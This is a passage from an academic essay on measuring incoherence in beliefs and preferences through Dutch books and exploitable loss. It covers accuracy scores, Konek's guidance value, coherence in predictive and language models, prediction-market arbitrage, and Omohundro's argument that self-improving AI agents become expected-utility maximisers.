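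Isaac Levi objected that if an agent could consider all its options together and doesn't, its way of deliberating is irrational, whatever its beliefs. Rabinowicz answers that this asks too much, since practically every decision leaves out some more elaborate option. That seems right, but Levi's objection shows that a sure loss could be a sign of a fault in the agent's beliefs, its valuations or its way of deciding. There might also be no fault at all, as with the couple.

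### From a sign to a measure

If the loss itself is the harm, a larger loss is a greater harm whenever somebody collects it. But nothing yet shows that a larger loss means a larger fault if the loss is only a sign of one. The couple, for example, would score 0.10 on the neutral/sum scale, the same as the single incoherent agent, even though they may have no fault to measure.

One could try to measure a single agent's inconsistency by the difference between its two valuations of the same thing. The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 values the bet on rain at both 0.60 and 0.40, a difference of 0.20. For credences of 0.9 and 0.9, the valuations are 0.90 and 0.10, a difference of 0.80. But the first agent's two valuations of the coin gamble differ by only 0.10, so the result depends on which gamble one uses. It also isn't obvious that one should take the difference rather than the ratio. If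 someone values a ticket at both 0.02 and 0.01, the valuations differ by only 0.01, but one is twice the other, whereas 0.60 is only one and a half times 0.40.

If Christensen is right that the fault lies in the beliefs, the measure should apply to beliefs directly. One candidate is the distance to the nearest coherent credences, which equals the neutral/sum score. That equality doesn't show that beliefs further from coherence are worse, or that they are worse in proportion to the largest gap rather than, say, the sum of the gaps. Both claims still need an argument. Konek mentions two uses of credences, guiding action and estimating what is true, and a fault could count as larger if it made the credences worse for either.

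## What the score leaves out: accuracy and the quality of decisions

If credences are for estimating what is true and for guiding action, an agent that lowers its exploitable loss should improve at one or both. Staffel argues that it can improve at both at once. Konek agrees that it is worth getting closer to coherence, but he denies that exploitable loss measures how well credences guide action.

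### Gains on the way to coherence

Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, answers the complaint that the laws of probability are too demanding for people by arguing that people can approximate them. But that answer needs a reason why being closer to coherence is better. If only perfect coherence had benefits, people who could never reach it would gain nothing by trying. According to Jackson's *Settling the Unsettled*, the thesis of Staffel's later book is that more rational thinkers enjoy more of the benefits of rationality.

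De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, describe the strategy for showing that less incoherent credences are better. The first step is to find something valuable that coherent credences have. Two candidates are safety from Dutch books and accuracy. The second step is to find a way of measuring distance from coherence so that reducing the distance brings more of the valuable thing.

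The usual measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between each credence and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). The studies of language models described earlier average these squares, while Konek adds them up. In both versions, a lower score means more accurate credences.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. However the coin lands, one credence is wrong by 0.8 and the other by 0.2, so the Brier score is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The table shows the Brier score and the exploitable loss as the agent raises both credences equally. The exploitable loss is the guaranteed loss divided by the total stake.

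| Credence in heads and in tails | Exploitable loss | Brier score, however the coin lands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

Every step lowers the exploitable loss and improves accuracy, whether the coin lands heads or tails. The gains in accuracy shrink from 0.10 to 0.06 to 0.02.

This result holds beyond coins, and the geometry of the coin case shows why. The agent's credences in heads and tails are the coordinates of a point. The truth is (1, 0) if the coin lands heads and (0, 1) if it lands tails, and the coherent credences are the points on the straight line between the two. The Brier score is the squared distance from the agent's point to the truth. The nearest coherent point is (0.5, 0.5), and the line to it from the agent's point meets the coherent line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the agent's squared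 distance from either truth is therefore its squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) plus the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that truth, or 0.18 + 0.50 = 0.68. The 0.18 is the inaccuracy that comes from incoherence, and moving to (0.5, 0.5) removes it however the coin lands.

With more propositions, the coherent credences form a solid shape with flat faces, and the possible truths are its corners. The angle at the nearest coherent point is then at least a right angle, so the guaranteed gain is at least the squared distance moved. Dragonevskiy extends this to partial repairs, which remove only the inconsistencies that an adversary limited to a few propositions could exploit. These repairs also improve the Brier score in every possible outcome.

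### Joshua's coin

Konek uses an example from the philosophers Kenny Easwaran, Branden Fitelson and James Joyce. Joshua has credence 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails, but he knows that the coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, so his credence in heads is right and his credence in tails is 0.6 too low. The table compares him with two repaired versions of himself and with a coherent crank who is convinced, for no good reason, that the coin favours heads. The expected score weights heads by 0.2 and tails by 0.8.

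| | Credence in heads | Credence in tails | Exploitable loss | Brier score if heads | Brier score if tails | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Nearest coherent repair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair to the known chances | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Coherent crank | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 1.30 |

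Nobody can make a Dutch book against the crank, yet his expected inaccuracy is nearly twice Joshua's. Konek makes the same point about conspiracy theorists and expert forecasters. Both groups may be perfectly coherent, but the forecasters' credences are much better to act on.

Exploitable loss reflects only the part of a person's expected score that comes from incoherence. Because the coin is random, even someone whose credences match the chances expects a score of 0.32. Any excess over 0.32 is the squared distance between a person's credences and the chances. Joshua's excess is 0.36. Half of it, 0.18, comes from incoherence, and the other half is the squared distance between the chances and the coherent credences nearest to his. The crank's excess is 0.98, and none of it comes from incoherence, so exploitable loss leaves out all of it.

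The nearest coherent repair improves Joshua's accuracy however the coin lands, while the repair to the known chances makes him less accurate if it lands heads. Joshua should still prefer the second, since he knows that heads is unlikely. Konek quotes Joyce's remark that northern Manitoba has a better climate than an Antarctic research station in every season, but that he isn't recommending it by saying so. Similarly, (0.5, 0.5) is more accurate than Joshua's credences in every outcome, but that doesn't make them good credences to have.

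Exploitable loss doesn't help Joshua choose a direction either. If he moves halfway towards any coherent pair of credences, his exploitable loss halves from 0.30 to 0.15, but his expected Brier score depends on which pair he chooses. It is 0.545 if he moves halfway to (0.5, 0.5), 0.41 if he moves halfway to the known chances, and 0.865 if he moves halfway to the crank's credences, which is worse than his starting score.

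Staffel can reply that she never offered general advice about which way to move. Konek acknowledges this, and he agrees that moving toward (0.5, 0.5) would be reasonable if Joshua knew nothing about the coin. With this reply, Staffel can defend her claim that some path to coherence brings gains, but not her use of exploitable loss to measure the practical part of those gains, which is what Konek mainly objects to.

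### A choice that the nearest repair makes worse

Konek's argument about decisions starts from a choice between two options, F and G.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected value at the known chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

Compared with G, F pays 4 more if the coin lands heads and 2 less if it lands tails. Choosing F is therefore like paying 2 for a ticket that returns 6 on heads. The ticket is worth buying only if the chance of heads is more than one third, so G is the better choice here.

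If Joshua uses his credence in heads, 0.2, he chooses G. If he uses his credence in tails, also 0.2, he treats heads as 80% likely and chooses F. If he is equally likely to use either credence, his expected payoff is 4.2, halfway between 3.8 for F and 4.6 for G. The nearest coherent repair sets both credences to 0.5, so he chooses F whichever one he uses, and his expected payoff falls to 3.8. After the repair to the known chances, he chooses G whichever one he uses, and his expected payoff rises to 4.6.

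The nearest repair does harm because it raises a credence that was already right. Joshua makes the wrong choice once his credence in heads passes one third. His credence in tails would lead him to the right choice only above two thirds, and this repair stops at 0.5. Konek shows that moving straight towards the known chances never has this defect in any choice between two options that depends on the coin, because neither credence can cross a threshold in the wrong direction.

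The nearest repair also raises Joshua's credence in tails, which improves his choices whenever the threshold for tails lies between 0.2 and 0.5. A single choice therefore can't show that the repair makes his decisions worse overall. A set of credences should be judged by all the decisions it might guide.

### Guidance value

Konek calls this broader measure guidance value, which is how well credences lead to good choices across the decisions an agent may face. He builds it by averaging how far each choice falls short of the best one the agent could have made if it had known the truth.

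Suppose someone offers an agent a bet that pays 1 if a proposition is true, at a price *q* between 0 and 1. If the agent's credence in the proposition is *x*, it buys the bet when *q* is below *x*.

- If the proposition is true, the agent should have bought at any price. Its mistake is to refuse when *q* is above *x*, and each refusal costs it 1 − *q*. If all prices are equally likely, the average cost is the integral of 1 − *q* from *x* to 1, which is (1 − *x*)²/2.
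- If the proposition is false, the agent should never have bought. Its mistake is to buy when *q* is below *x*, which costs it *q* each time. The average cost is the integral of *q* from 0 to *x*, which is *x*²/2.

In both cases the average loss is half the squared error. The Brier score therefore measures decision quality as well as accuracy for an agent that is equally likely to meet every price. Over one bet on heads and one on tails, Joshua loses a total of 0.34 on average through bad choices. The nearest repair lowers this to 0.25 and the known chances lower it to 0.16, while the crank loses 0.65. So the nearest repair improves Joshua's decisions overall, even though it worsens his choice between F and G.

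If prices near 0 and 1 are more common, mistakes about very likely and very unlikely propositions matter more. For instance, when the frequency of each price is proportional to 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), the same calculation gives the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the credence in whatever turns out to be true. Konek proves that, under weak assumptions, every guidance value built this way is strictly proper, meaning that someone who knows the chance of a proposition expects the best results only from a credence equal to that chance.

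Exploitable loss lacks this property, and it can give a worse score to credences that lead to better decisions. If Joshua moved to 0.2 in heads and 0.794 in tails, he would still be slightly incoherent and would score 0.003, whereas credences of 0.5 in each would score 0. Yet in every choice between two options that depends on the coin, his expected payoff is at least as high with the first pair of credences as with the second, and it is sometimes higher.

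### Konek's version of the argument

Konek keeps Staffel's strategy but replaces exploitable loss with guidance value. He argues that accuracy makes credences good for representing the world, that guidance value makes them good for acting on, and that strictly proper scores measure both. An incoherent agent can then make some small move towards coherence that improves both accuracy and guidance value, whatever the truth is. So it should prefer the new credences to its present ones.

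The argument works only if the two scores are sufficiently similar, because different scores have different ranges of moves that are certain to improve them. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation. A small move is certain to improve its logarithmic score only if it cuts the 0.9 by between 0.5 and 1.125 times as much as it cuts the 0.2. For the spherical score, which is also strictly proper, the range is about 1.18 to 2.65 times. These ranges don't overlap, so no small move is certain to improve both scores. The range for the Brier score is about 0.89 to 2 times, which overlaps with both.

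Konek admits he has no full defence of the assumption that an agent's two scores are similar enough. The score for decisions depends on which choices the agent is likely to face, and it isn't obvious why this should have much to do with how one ought to measure accuracy. He considers letting the weights reflect how much the agent cares about each kind of choice, but rejects this as wishful thinking, since caring about a choice doesn't make it likely to arise. His proof is also limited to credences in one proposition and its negation, and his guidance value to choices between two options.

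These gaps limit the argument that becoming more coherent always improves both accuracy and the quality of decisions. They don't affect the objection to exploitable loss, which relies only on the cases of Joshua and the crank. The drawback of using guidance value instead is that it requires more information. We can calculate exploitable loss from the credences alone, but guidance value also depends on the truth, or at least on the chances, and on the decisions the agent will face.

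### Predictions that disagree with later predictions

The woman who expected her memory to fade lost money because her later prices were inconsistent with her present ones. Statistical models can be inconsistent in the same way when they use approximate methods to learn from new data. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) measures this incoherence and tests when it matters for decisions.

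Suppose that on Friday a model gives a probability of 0.6 to rain on Sunday. It assigns equal probability to low and high air pressure on Saturday, and would change its prediction to 0.8 if the pressure is low or 0.2 if it is high. The average of these future predictions is 0.5. Reason and colleagues call a model coherent if its current prediction equals this average, and this model's prediction is 0.1 too high. An adversary can exploit the difference with three trades.

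1. On Friday it sells the model, for 0.60, a bet that pays 1 if it rains on Sunday.
2. On Friday it also pays the model 0.50 for a promise to hand over, on Saturday, whatever the bet is then worth to the model.
3. On Saturday it buys the bet back at the model's new price.

On Saturday the model pays out 0.80 or 0.20 on its promise and receives the same amount from the bet. It ends up 0.10 poorer whatever the air pressure or weather.

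Reason and colleagues turn this loss into a score by dividing it by the model's starting wealth. They limit the stakes by requiring the model to have enough at all times to cover the most it might owe on everything it has sold, without counting the bets it holds. Suppose the model starts with 1 and the bet pays *s* instead of 1. After Friday's trades the model has 1 − 0.1*s*, which must be at least *s*. The largest possible *s* is therefore 1/1.1, and the loss is 0.1/1.1, or about 9% of the model's starting wealth.

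Let *D* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the current prediction and the average future prediction give to the same event. Reason and colleagues prove that the largest share of wealth an adversary can take as a sure loss is *D*/(1 + *D*). This share is at most one half, since *D* is at most 1. It is zero exactly when the two predictions agree, and it doesn't depend on whether either is accurate.

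### When incoherence changes a choice

Most models never face an adversary, but the same disagreement can affect their decisions, such as which new data to collect. A common formula values new data as the uncertainty of the model's current prediction minus the expected uncertainty of its prediction after seeing the data. Another formula replaces the first term with the uncertainty of the average future prediction. The two formulas give the same value for a coherent model, so researchers have used them interchangeably, but they can give different values for an incoherent one.

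Reason and colleagues call a model "action coherent" if replacing its current prediction with its average future prediction, everywhere in the formula for choosing an action, leaves the choice unchanged. Whether a model meets this definition depends on the formula and the set of available actions. A coherent model is always action coherent, but an incoherent model can be action coherent too. For example, if the difference between the two predictions shifts the value of every action by the same amount, the choice stays the same, however large the difference.

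A simple example starts with a straight line fitted to five data points and compares two places to take the next measurement, A and B. One model updated exactly, while the other used a common approximation that ignores the connection between the line's height and slope. The table gives the value of each measurement in nats, a unit of information.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
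| Exact model, either formula | 0.081 | 0.068 | A |
| Approximate model, current prediction | 0.013 | 0.037 | B |
| Approximate model, average future prediction | 0.045 | 0.014 | A |

In a larger version of this experiment, each model started with 25 data points and chose 100 more, one at a time. When the approximate model used the formula that includes its current prediction, it ended up with worse data than if it had picked points at random. When it used the other formula, its later predictions lost on average only 0.008 nats more than if it had chosen its data by exact updating.

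Reason and colleagues then tested eight kinds of approximate model on 1,000 artificial classification problems. The two formulas chose different data in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model, and the formula that used the current prediction did worse on average. To compare the models' incoherence, they used a ratio instead of the sure loss, because *D* is hard to estimate from a limited number of updates. The ratio compares how far a model's predictions drift on average with how much they vary in response to the data. It predicted how much incoherence distorted the formula well, with a rank correlation of 0.73 within each problem.

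But the ratio did not predict the loss from a disagreement between the formulas, which depended mainly on how accurate the model was to begin with. Two of the eight models were about equally incoherent. The formulas disagreed in 80% of decisions for the first, with a loss of 0.030 nats per disagreement, and in 26% for the second, with a loss of 0.0035 nats. Averaged over all decisions, the first model lost about 26 times as much as the second.

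Accurate models can also be quite incoherent. Versions of TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables, had the lowest error on seven of eight real datasets. But on all five classification tasks, TabPFN's incoherence ratio was at least ten times that of a standard approximation that was nearly coherent but generally less accurate. So the close match between coherence and accuracy that Andrews and Sarkar found across language models doesn't hold for predictive models in general.

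A model may be incoherent because its update corrects an earlier mistake. Incoherence shows that present and future predictions disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Reason and colleagues compared two ways of updating a model that summarises its data with a small number of reference points. One kept the old points and the other chose new ones after seeing the new data. With 14 points, both methods started from identical predictions, but the one that chose new points was about seven times as incoherent, with a ratio of 0.45 against 0.066. Its updated predictions were still closer to those of exact updating, with an average error of 0.12 nats against 0.17.

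### Training a model to lower its score

The score leaves out accuracy, so a developer who trains a model only to lower the score may get a coherent model that knows very little. This happened in Dragonevskiy's experiments. He trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to answer factual questions. In half the runs he added a penalty equal to the profit an adversary could make against the model. The adversary could bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two question formats.

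A later experiment added a calibration term, a Brier penalty on claims whose truth Dragonevskiy knew. The table gives averages over the runs for both experiments. The last column covers questions that require several comparisons in a row.

| Training | Score on claims and their negations | Profit across formats | Facts correct | Chains of comparisons correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.099 | 55% | 72% |
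| First experiment: facts only | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86% | 95% |
| First experiment: facts and adversary | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Second experiment: facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Second experiment: facts, adversary and calibration | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

Training on facts alone made the model much more accurate and somewhat less coherent. Adding the adversary in the first experiment nearly eliminated the incoherence between claims and their negations, but in two of the four runs the model did no better than chance on chains of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of failure, in which the model either gave every claim a credence near 0.5 or gave extreme credences that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth. A model can pass the adversary's tests either by answering 50% to everything or by being certain of a consistent set of falsehoods.

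With the calibration term, eight of ten runs met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. The calibration term may not be the only reason, because the second experiment also gave the adversary's penalty less weight and kept the best version of the model from each run. Four further runs with the original weight were also accurate, so the lower weight was probably not essential.

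Calibration could not replace the adversary either. When Dragonevskiy used the calibration term without the adversary, the score on negations fell only to 0.118, and the profit across formats didn't fall at all. The adversary made the model's answers consistent with one another, and calibration kept the model from settling on answers that were consistent but wrong.

He also tried repairing the untrained model's credences directly, by moving them to the nearest coherent ones. This raised the share of correct answers from 53% to 61% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but lowered it from 50% to 47% on pairs of differently worded questions. Such repairs have been proved to always improve the Brier score, but they can reduce the average error while moving an answer to the wrong side of 0.5. Suppose a model gives a true claim a credence of 0.6 in one wording and 0.3 in another. The repair moves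 both to 0.45. The Brier score improves from 0.65 to 0.605, but the number of correct answers falls from one to zero. Joshua's choice between F and G went wrong for the same reason, with a threshold of one third instead of one half.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, had a median score close to zero before any of this training. To check whether this reflected sensible uncertainty, Dragonevskiy measured the confidence of its answers on a scale from 0 (a credence of 0.5) to 1 (complete certainty). Its confidence was close to 1 on almost every claim, though some claims were about invented people and objects, where even a well-informed model would often have no reason to be confident. He concludes that part of the apparent improvement with size comes from growing confidence, which exploitable loss can't distinguish from knowledge. SmolLM3-3B, a model from a different family, was much more confident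 about real things than invented ones, but its median score of 0.019 was higher than Qwen2.5-7B's.

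## Losses too small to be worth preventing

An agent's exploitable loss can be too small to justify the effort of reducing it. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay in defence of expected utility theory, describes someone with circular preferences among three pizza toppings. He pays a penny for one swap, makes two more for free, and ends up with the slice he started with. Some better way of choosing must exist, but most people would spend time worth more than a penny finding it.

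Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that the effort of becoming coherent could have gone into something more useful, such as learning about the stock market. *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, gives an example of how large the difference can be. Someone who is 99% confident that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1% confident that it does, is coherent. Someone who is 99.9% confident that it does, and 1% confident that it doesn't, is incoherent, because the two add up to 100.9%. By one estimate, a belief like the first person's led to the loss of about 330,000 lives in South Africa, where the government failed to start a treatment programme in time, while correcting the second person's extra 0.9% would have saved nobody.

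Checking beliefs for inconsistencies also takes computation. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances, which makes 3,000 beliefs and 4,498,500 pairs. They say that checking one pair a second would take over six years of working days, but the correct figure is about 156 eight-hour days. That is still a lot of work, and it would miss any inconsistency that involves three or more beliefs.

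The remaining drawback of becoming coherent is that an agent with circular preferences has to give one of them up. The academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A could do this by switching to preferring A to C. She would then be willing to pay to exchange C for A, which she now considers worse. Bales raises this problem for an AI system that trains its own successor and cares what the successor brings about.

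### When prevention pays

Prevention is worth its cost if

encounters × chance × rate × stake > cost of prevention.

An encounter is an occasion when someone could bet or trade with the agent. The chance is the probability that this person finds and uses a Dutch book or money pump. The rate is the guaranteed loss per unit staked, which for credences is the neutral/sum score. The stake is the total amount bet in one encounter.

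Suppose an agent has 1,000 encounters, with a 1% chance of being exploited in each. Each exploitation takes 0.002 of a stake of 100, or 0.20. On average, the agent is exploited ten times and loses 2 in total, so a repair that costs more than 2 is not worth making. If every encounter led to exploitation, the expected loss would be 200.

The rate of 0.002 is about what Andrews and Sarkar measured for the most coherent of their fifteen models, although nobody could trade on those forecasts. The 1% is only an illustration, and the true chance may be much lower. Bales points out that an adversary must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and be able to do so. For example, an adversary can't exploit inconsistent preferences about a rare mineral without having some of it. Arkes and colleagues found 107 articles on money pumps, none of which showed a person repeatedly losing money through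 circular preferences. They add that few researchers had looked for costs, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that there are none.

The left side of the condition can also overstate the benefit of a repair. Bales notes that people usually take advantage of one another through fraud, threats or better information, and coherence doesn't protect against these. If half of the adversaries would switch to fraud once the Dutch book was gone, the repair would save the agent 1 instead of 2.

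### How a small loss can grow

Defenders of coherence can reply that these figures are too low. The table shows how the expected loss changes under three of their replies.

| Situation | Encounters | Chance | Rate | Stake | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 100 | 2 |
| An adversary knows the book and keeps returning | 1,000 | 1 | 0.002 | 100 | 200 |
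| The same adversary also raises the stake | 1,000 | 1 | 0.002 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| A thousand copies of the agent share the flaw | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 100 | 2,000 |

The total loss in the original example is only 2, even over 1,000 encounters, so recurrence alone doesn't make small losses worth preventing. Recurrence matters much more if an adversary who has succeeded once comes back, because the chance of exploitation then rises from 1% to nearly 100%.

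Real traders do repeat an exploit that works. On Polymarket, a site where people trade bets on future events, the prices of bets on all the possible outcomes should add up to $1. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders made about $40 million in the year to April 2025 from prices that did not. The most successful account made $2.0 million over 4,049 transactions, or about $500 each. However, the losses were spread across many traders rather than falling on a single agent. Some of the profit may also not have been guaranteed, because the estimate groups together purchases made up to about an hour apart, and prices could have moved in between.

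Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, counted fewer kinds of trade under stricter rules and found $1.12 million. About 97% of it came from trades where the site let traders convert some of their bets into cash at once. The rest came from trades that tied up the trader's money until the outcome was known. In a separate sample of prices from 2026, the mispricings that traders could convert at once were also rarer and seemed to disappear sooner. Whether an adversary returns therefore seems to depend on how soon it gets its money back, as well as on the rate.

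The chance of exploitation also depends on the total an adversary could make. In the original example, even an adversary who exploited every encounter would make only 200. If finding the book would cost 300, the adversary has no reason to look for it, so the small size of the loss partly protects the agent. This protection disappears if the adversary can choose the stake. At a stake of 10,000, the same book is worth 20,000, far more than the cost of finding it.

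Copies of an AI system have a similar effect. If a thousand copies have 1,000 encounters each, and each encounter has a 1% chance of exploitation, the expected loss is 2,000 whether the copies share one flaw or each has its own. But an adversary who finds a shared flaw can exploit it in all one million encounters, for a gain of up to 200,000, whereas separate flaws would require a new search for each copy. Many more adversaries will therefore think the search worthwhile if the flaw is shared.

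There is some evidence that copies of a model tend to make the same errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. When *N* forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the group is about as informative as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, or 1.4 in this case. Using forty copies hardly changed this. These errors were factual mistakes rather than inconsistencies, but an adversary who found a bad price in one copy could reasonably try the same bet against the others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the same concern about institutions that all rely on one model.

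Errors were less correlated between different models, at about 0.40, so an owner could run several models to make each flaw an adversary discovers less useful. But if two models give the same event different probabilities, an adversary can buy from one and sell to the other, and the owner loses money as the married couple with a joint account did. An advantage of copies sharing a flaw is that the developer can repair them all at once. A repair that costs 1,000 isn't worthwhile for one agent that expects to lose 2, but it is for a thousand copies that together expect to lose 2,000.

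Some losses, like the supermarket shoppers' waste, occur without an adversary. The 2017 essay describes one that would be very large. Robert runs a hospital and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people, or $10,000 on hygiene training that saves about a hundred. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the other two, he saves one life, when $110,000 of the same money would have saved about 103. This loss occurs even if nobody discovers his inconsistency, so the chance in the formula is 1.

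This is the most convincing reply, but it supports only a limited repair. Bales observes that losses that arise without an adversary give an agent reason to be coherent in the choices it is likely to face, whereas an adversary might seek out any inconsistency. Robert therefore needs to compare the hospital's actual options consistently, but he gains nothing by being consistent about options that no hospital will ever have.

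### Cheaper ways to limit the loss

An agent can also reduce its losses without becoming coherent, by limiting its stakes. If it never stakes more than 10 in an encounter, even an adversary who exploits all 1,000 encounters can take only 20. The limit has to apply to everything an adversary bets, since otherwise the adversary could split a large bet into many small ones or open several accounts. A limit also forces the agent to turn down large trades that would have been good for it.

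Another defence is to stop after the first loss, which in the original example is only 0.20. Experiments suggest that people can learn to do this. Someone may choose a lottery with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet price the first at $3 and the second at $5. An adversary can sell her the second lottery for $5, exchange it for the first, and buy that back for $3, leaving her $2 poorer. Arkes and colleagues searched for articles on such reversals and found 1,036, but only four tested whether the reversals cost anyone money. In one, 33% of choices were reversed at first, about half as many after three rounds of exploitation, and under 5% after nine. In another, the number of reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions. A third found that exploitation lowered the average cost of a reversal by 39% but didn't make reversals less common.

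Stopping works only if the agent notices the loss and remembers it. A language model that answers each user in a separate conversation may do neither. If a thousand copies each stop after their own first loss, they lose 200 in total, compared with 0.20 if the developer notices the first loss and stops them all.

The agent could also repair only the inconsistency that the adversary exploited. This takes less work than becoming fully coherent, and if the adversary then has to search for another Dutch book, the chance of exploitation falls again. But even one kind of inconsistency can be hard to remove. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. If the model adjusts each forecast to fit the next, the first two become about 0.55 and 0.65, which are as far apart as before.

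Repeating the adjustment made GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent in experiments, but each repetition can double the number of forecasts needed, so four rounds may take 16 forecasts to produce one answer. Adjusting for both opposites and paraphrases improved consistency on both. The gains did not reliably extend to other kinds of consistency check, so an adversary could look there for a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss.

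The condition for prevention is therefore best applied to one inconsistency at a time. Bales suggests that an AI system might become coherent mainly in the situations it meets most often, or in those where exploitation is most likely. Anyone who predicts coherence in more situations has to explain why the remaining inconsistencies would be worth removing.

### Unimportant faults and small faults

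The objection shows that an inconsistency may not be worth repairing, which does not imply that the agent is nearly rational. For example, two agents might each have 1,000 encounters and a 1% chance of exploitation.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Rate | Stake | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.005 | 10,000 | 500 |

The second agent is 80 times closer to coherence than the first but has far more reason to change, because the first bets so little that its fault hardly matters. Of the four quantities in the formula, only the rate measures how inconsistent the credences are. If the loss is small because the rate is small, the credences are close to coherent, at least on the propositions the agent had to price. Nascimento proves a similar result for choices that vary at random, showing that a limit on what an adversary can gain with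 capped bets also limits how far the choices are from those that some mixture of fixed rankings would produce. But if the loss is small because the stakes are low or adversaries are rare, we can't infer anything about the agent's rationality from it.

With purchases, even the rate of loss can mislead. In *Revealed Preference Tests using Supermarket Data*, an early version of their supermarket study, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2010) concluded from the small cost of the money pumps that most households were "close to being rational". They had good reason to measure the cost as a share of spending, not just in dollars, but the result also depends on how much prices vary. The shopper who always buys more of the more expensive fruit loses 20% of her spending when the two prices are 1 and 2. If the prices were 1 and 1.05, she would spend 3.10 each week when the other bundle cost 3.05, and the money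 pump index would be only 1.6%.

She buys the same fruit in both cases. Ignoring a difference of 0.05 is arguably a smaller mistake than ignoring a difference of 1, and a shopper who ignores small differences may well notice large ones. But purchases made when prices hardly differ can't show whether she would notice a large difference. The low index shows only that she wasted little at those prices, not that she is close to rational.

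A small fault can matter a great deal in one use and not at all in another. Paleka and colleagues say that if an election model gives a candidate a 48% chance in one run and 50% in the next, this is no reason to discard it as completely flawed. That is sensible for someone who only reads the forecasts. But if the model's owner offered to trade at both prices, an adversary could buy at 0.48 and sell at 0.50. The owner could lose 0.01 of the stake each time, or 1,000 over 1,000 encounters at a stake of 100.

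## Whether AI agents must repair their preferences

The prediction that advanced AI agents will make themselves coherent is older than today's language models. The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI systems able to improve themselves converge on one architecture, which derives from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) describes tendencies that advanced systems of any design will have unless something counteracts them. One of these is to approximate rational economic behaviour. He explained why in a talk on that paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), and one can break his reasoning into four steps:

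1. An agent that doesn't act as if it were maximising expected utility is open to exploitation, which means losing resources with no compensating benefit by its own values.
2. A capable agent that examines its own structure will notice these vulnerabilities, including ones that no competitor has yet used.
3. It can change its own software, and it has a reason to remove every irrationality that is not too expensive to remove.
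4. In the limit, it behaves as an expected utility maximiser.

Omohundro says that markets and natural selection also push agents towards rationality, but only where competitors currently exploit their mistakes. An academic with circular preferences who never meets the dean would feel no such pressure, whereas a self-improving AI in her position would work out how a dean could exploit its preferences and change them before one appeared.

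*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Steve Omohundro's work, distinguishes the claim that an AI system of a generic design could end up with the drives he describes from the stronger claim that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence for the weaker claim, but the argument from exploitation depends on the stronger one. Each step of that argument faces a different objection.

### Losses that need no adversary

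In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky judges an agent by whether it follows a dominated strategy, meaning one that does strictly worse than another strategy it could have followed. This test doesn't require a cunning adversary, so even an agent that rarely meets one can fail it. One of his examples involves Alice trading fruit.

| | Apples | Oranges |
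|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 1 |
| After giving 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| After giving 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| After giving 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Alice gave four apples for each of two oranges, then traded one orange for two apples and the other for three, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. Her trading partners may be three strangers who know nothing about her preferences. The loss need not go to anyone. Someone who keeps swapping pizza slices in a circle loses time that nobody else gains, and Omohundro describes a person who wastes time and energy driving between Memphis, New York and Chicago because each city seems better than the last.

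Yudkowsky's version makes the first step much more plausible for agents with circular preferences. It gives them a reason to be consistent about the choices they are likely to face, but Bales observed that only an adversary would seek out the unlikely ones.

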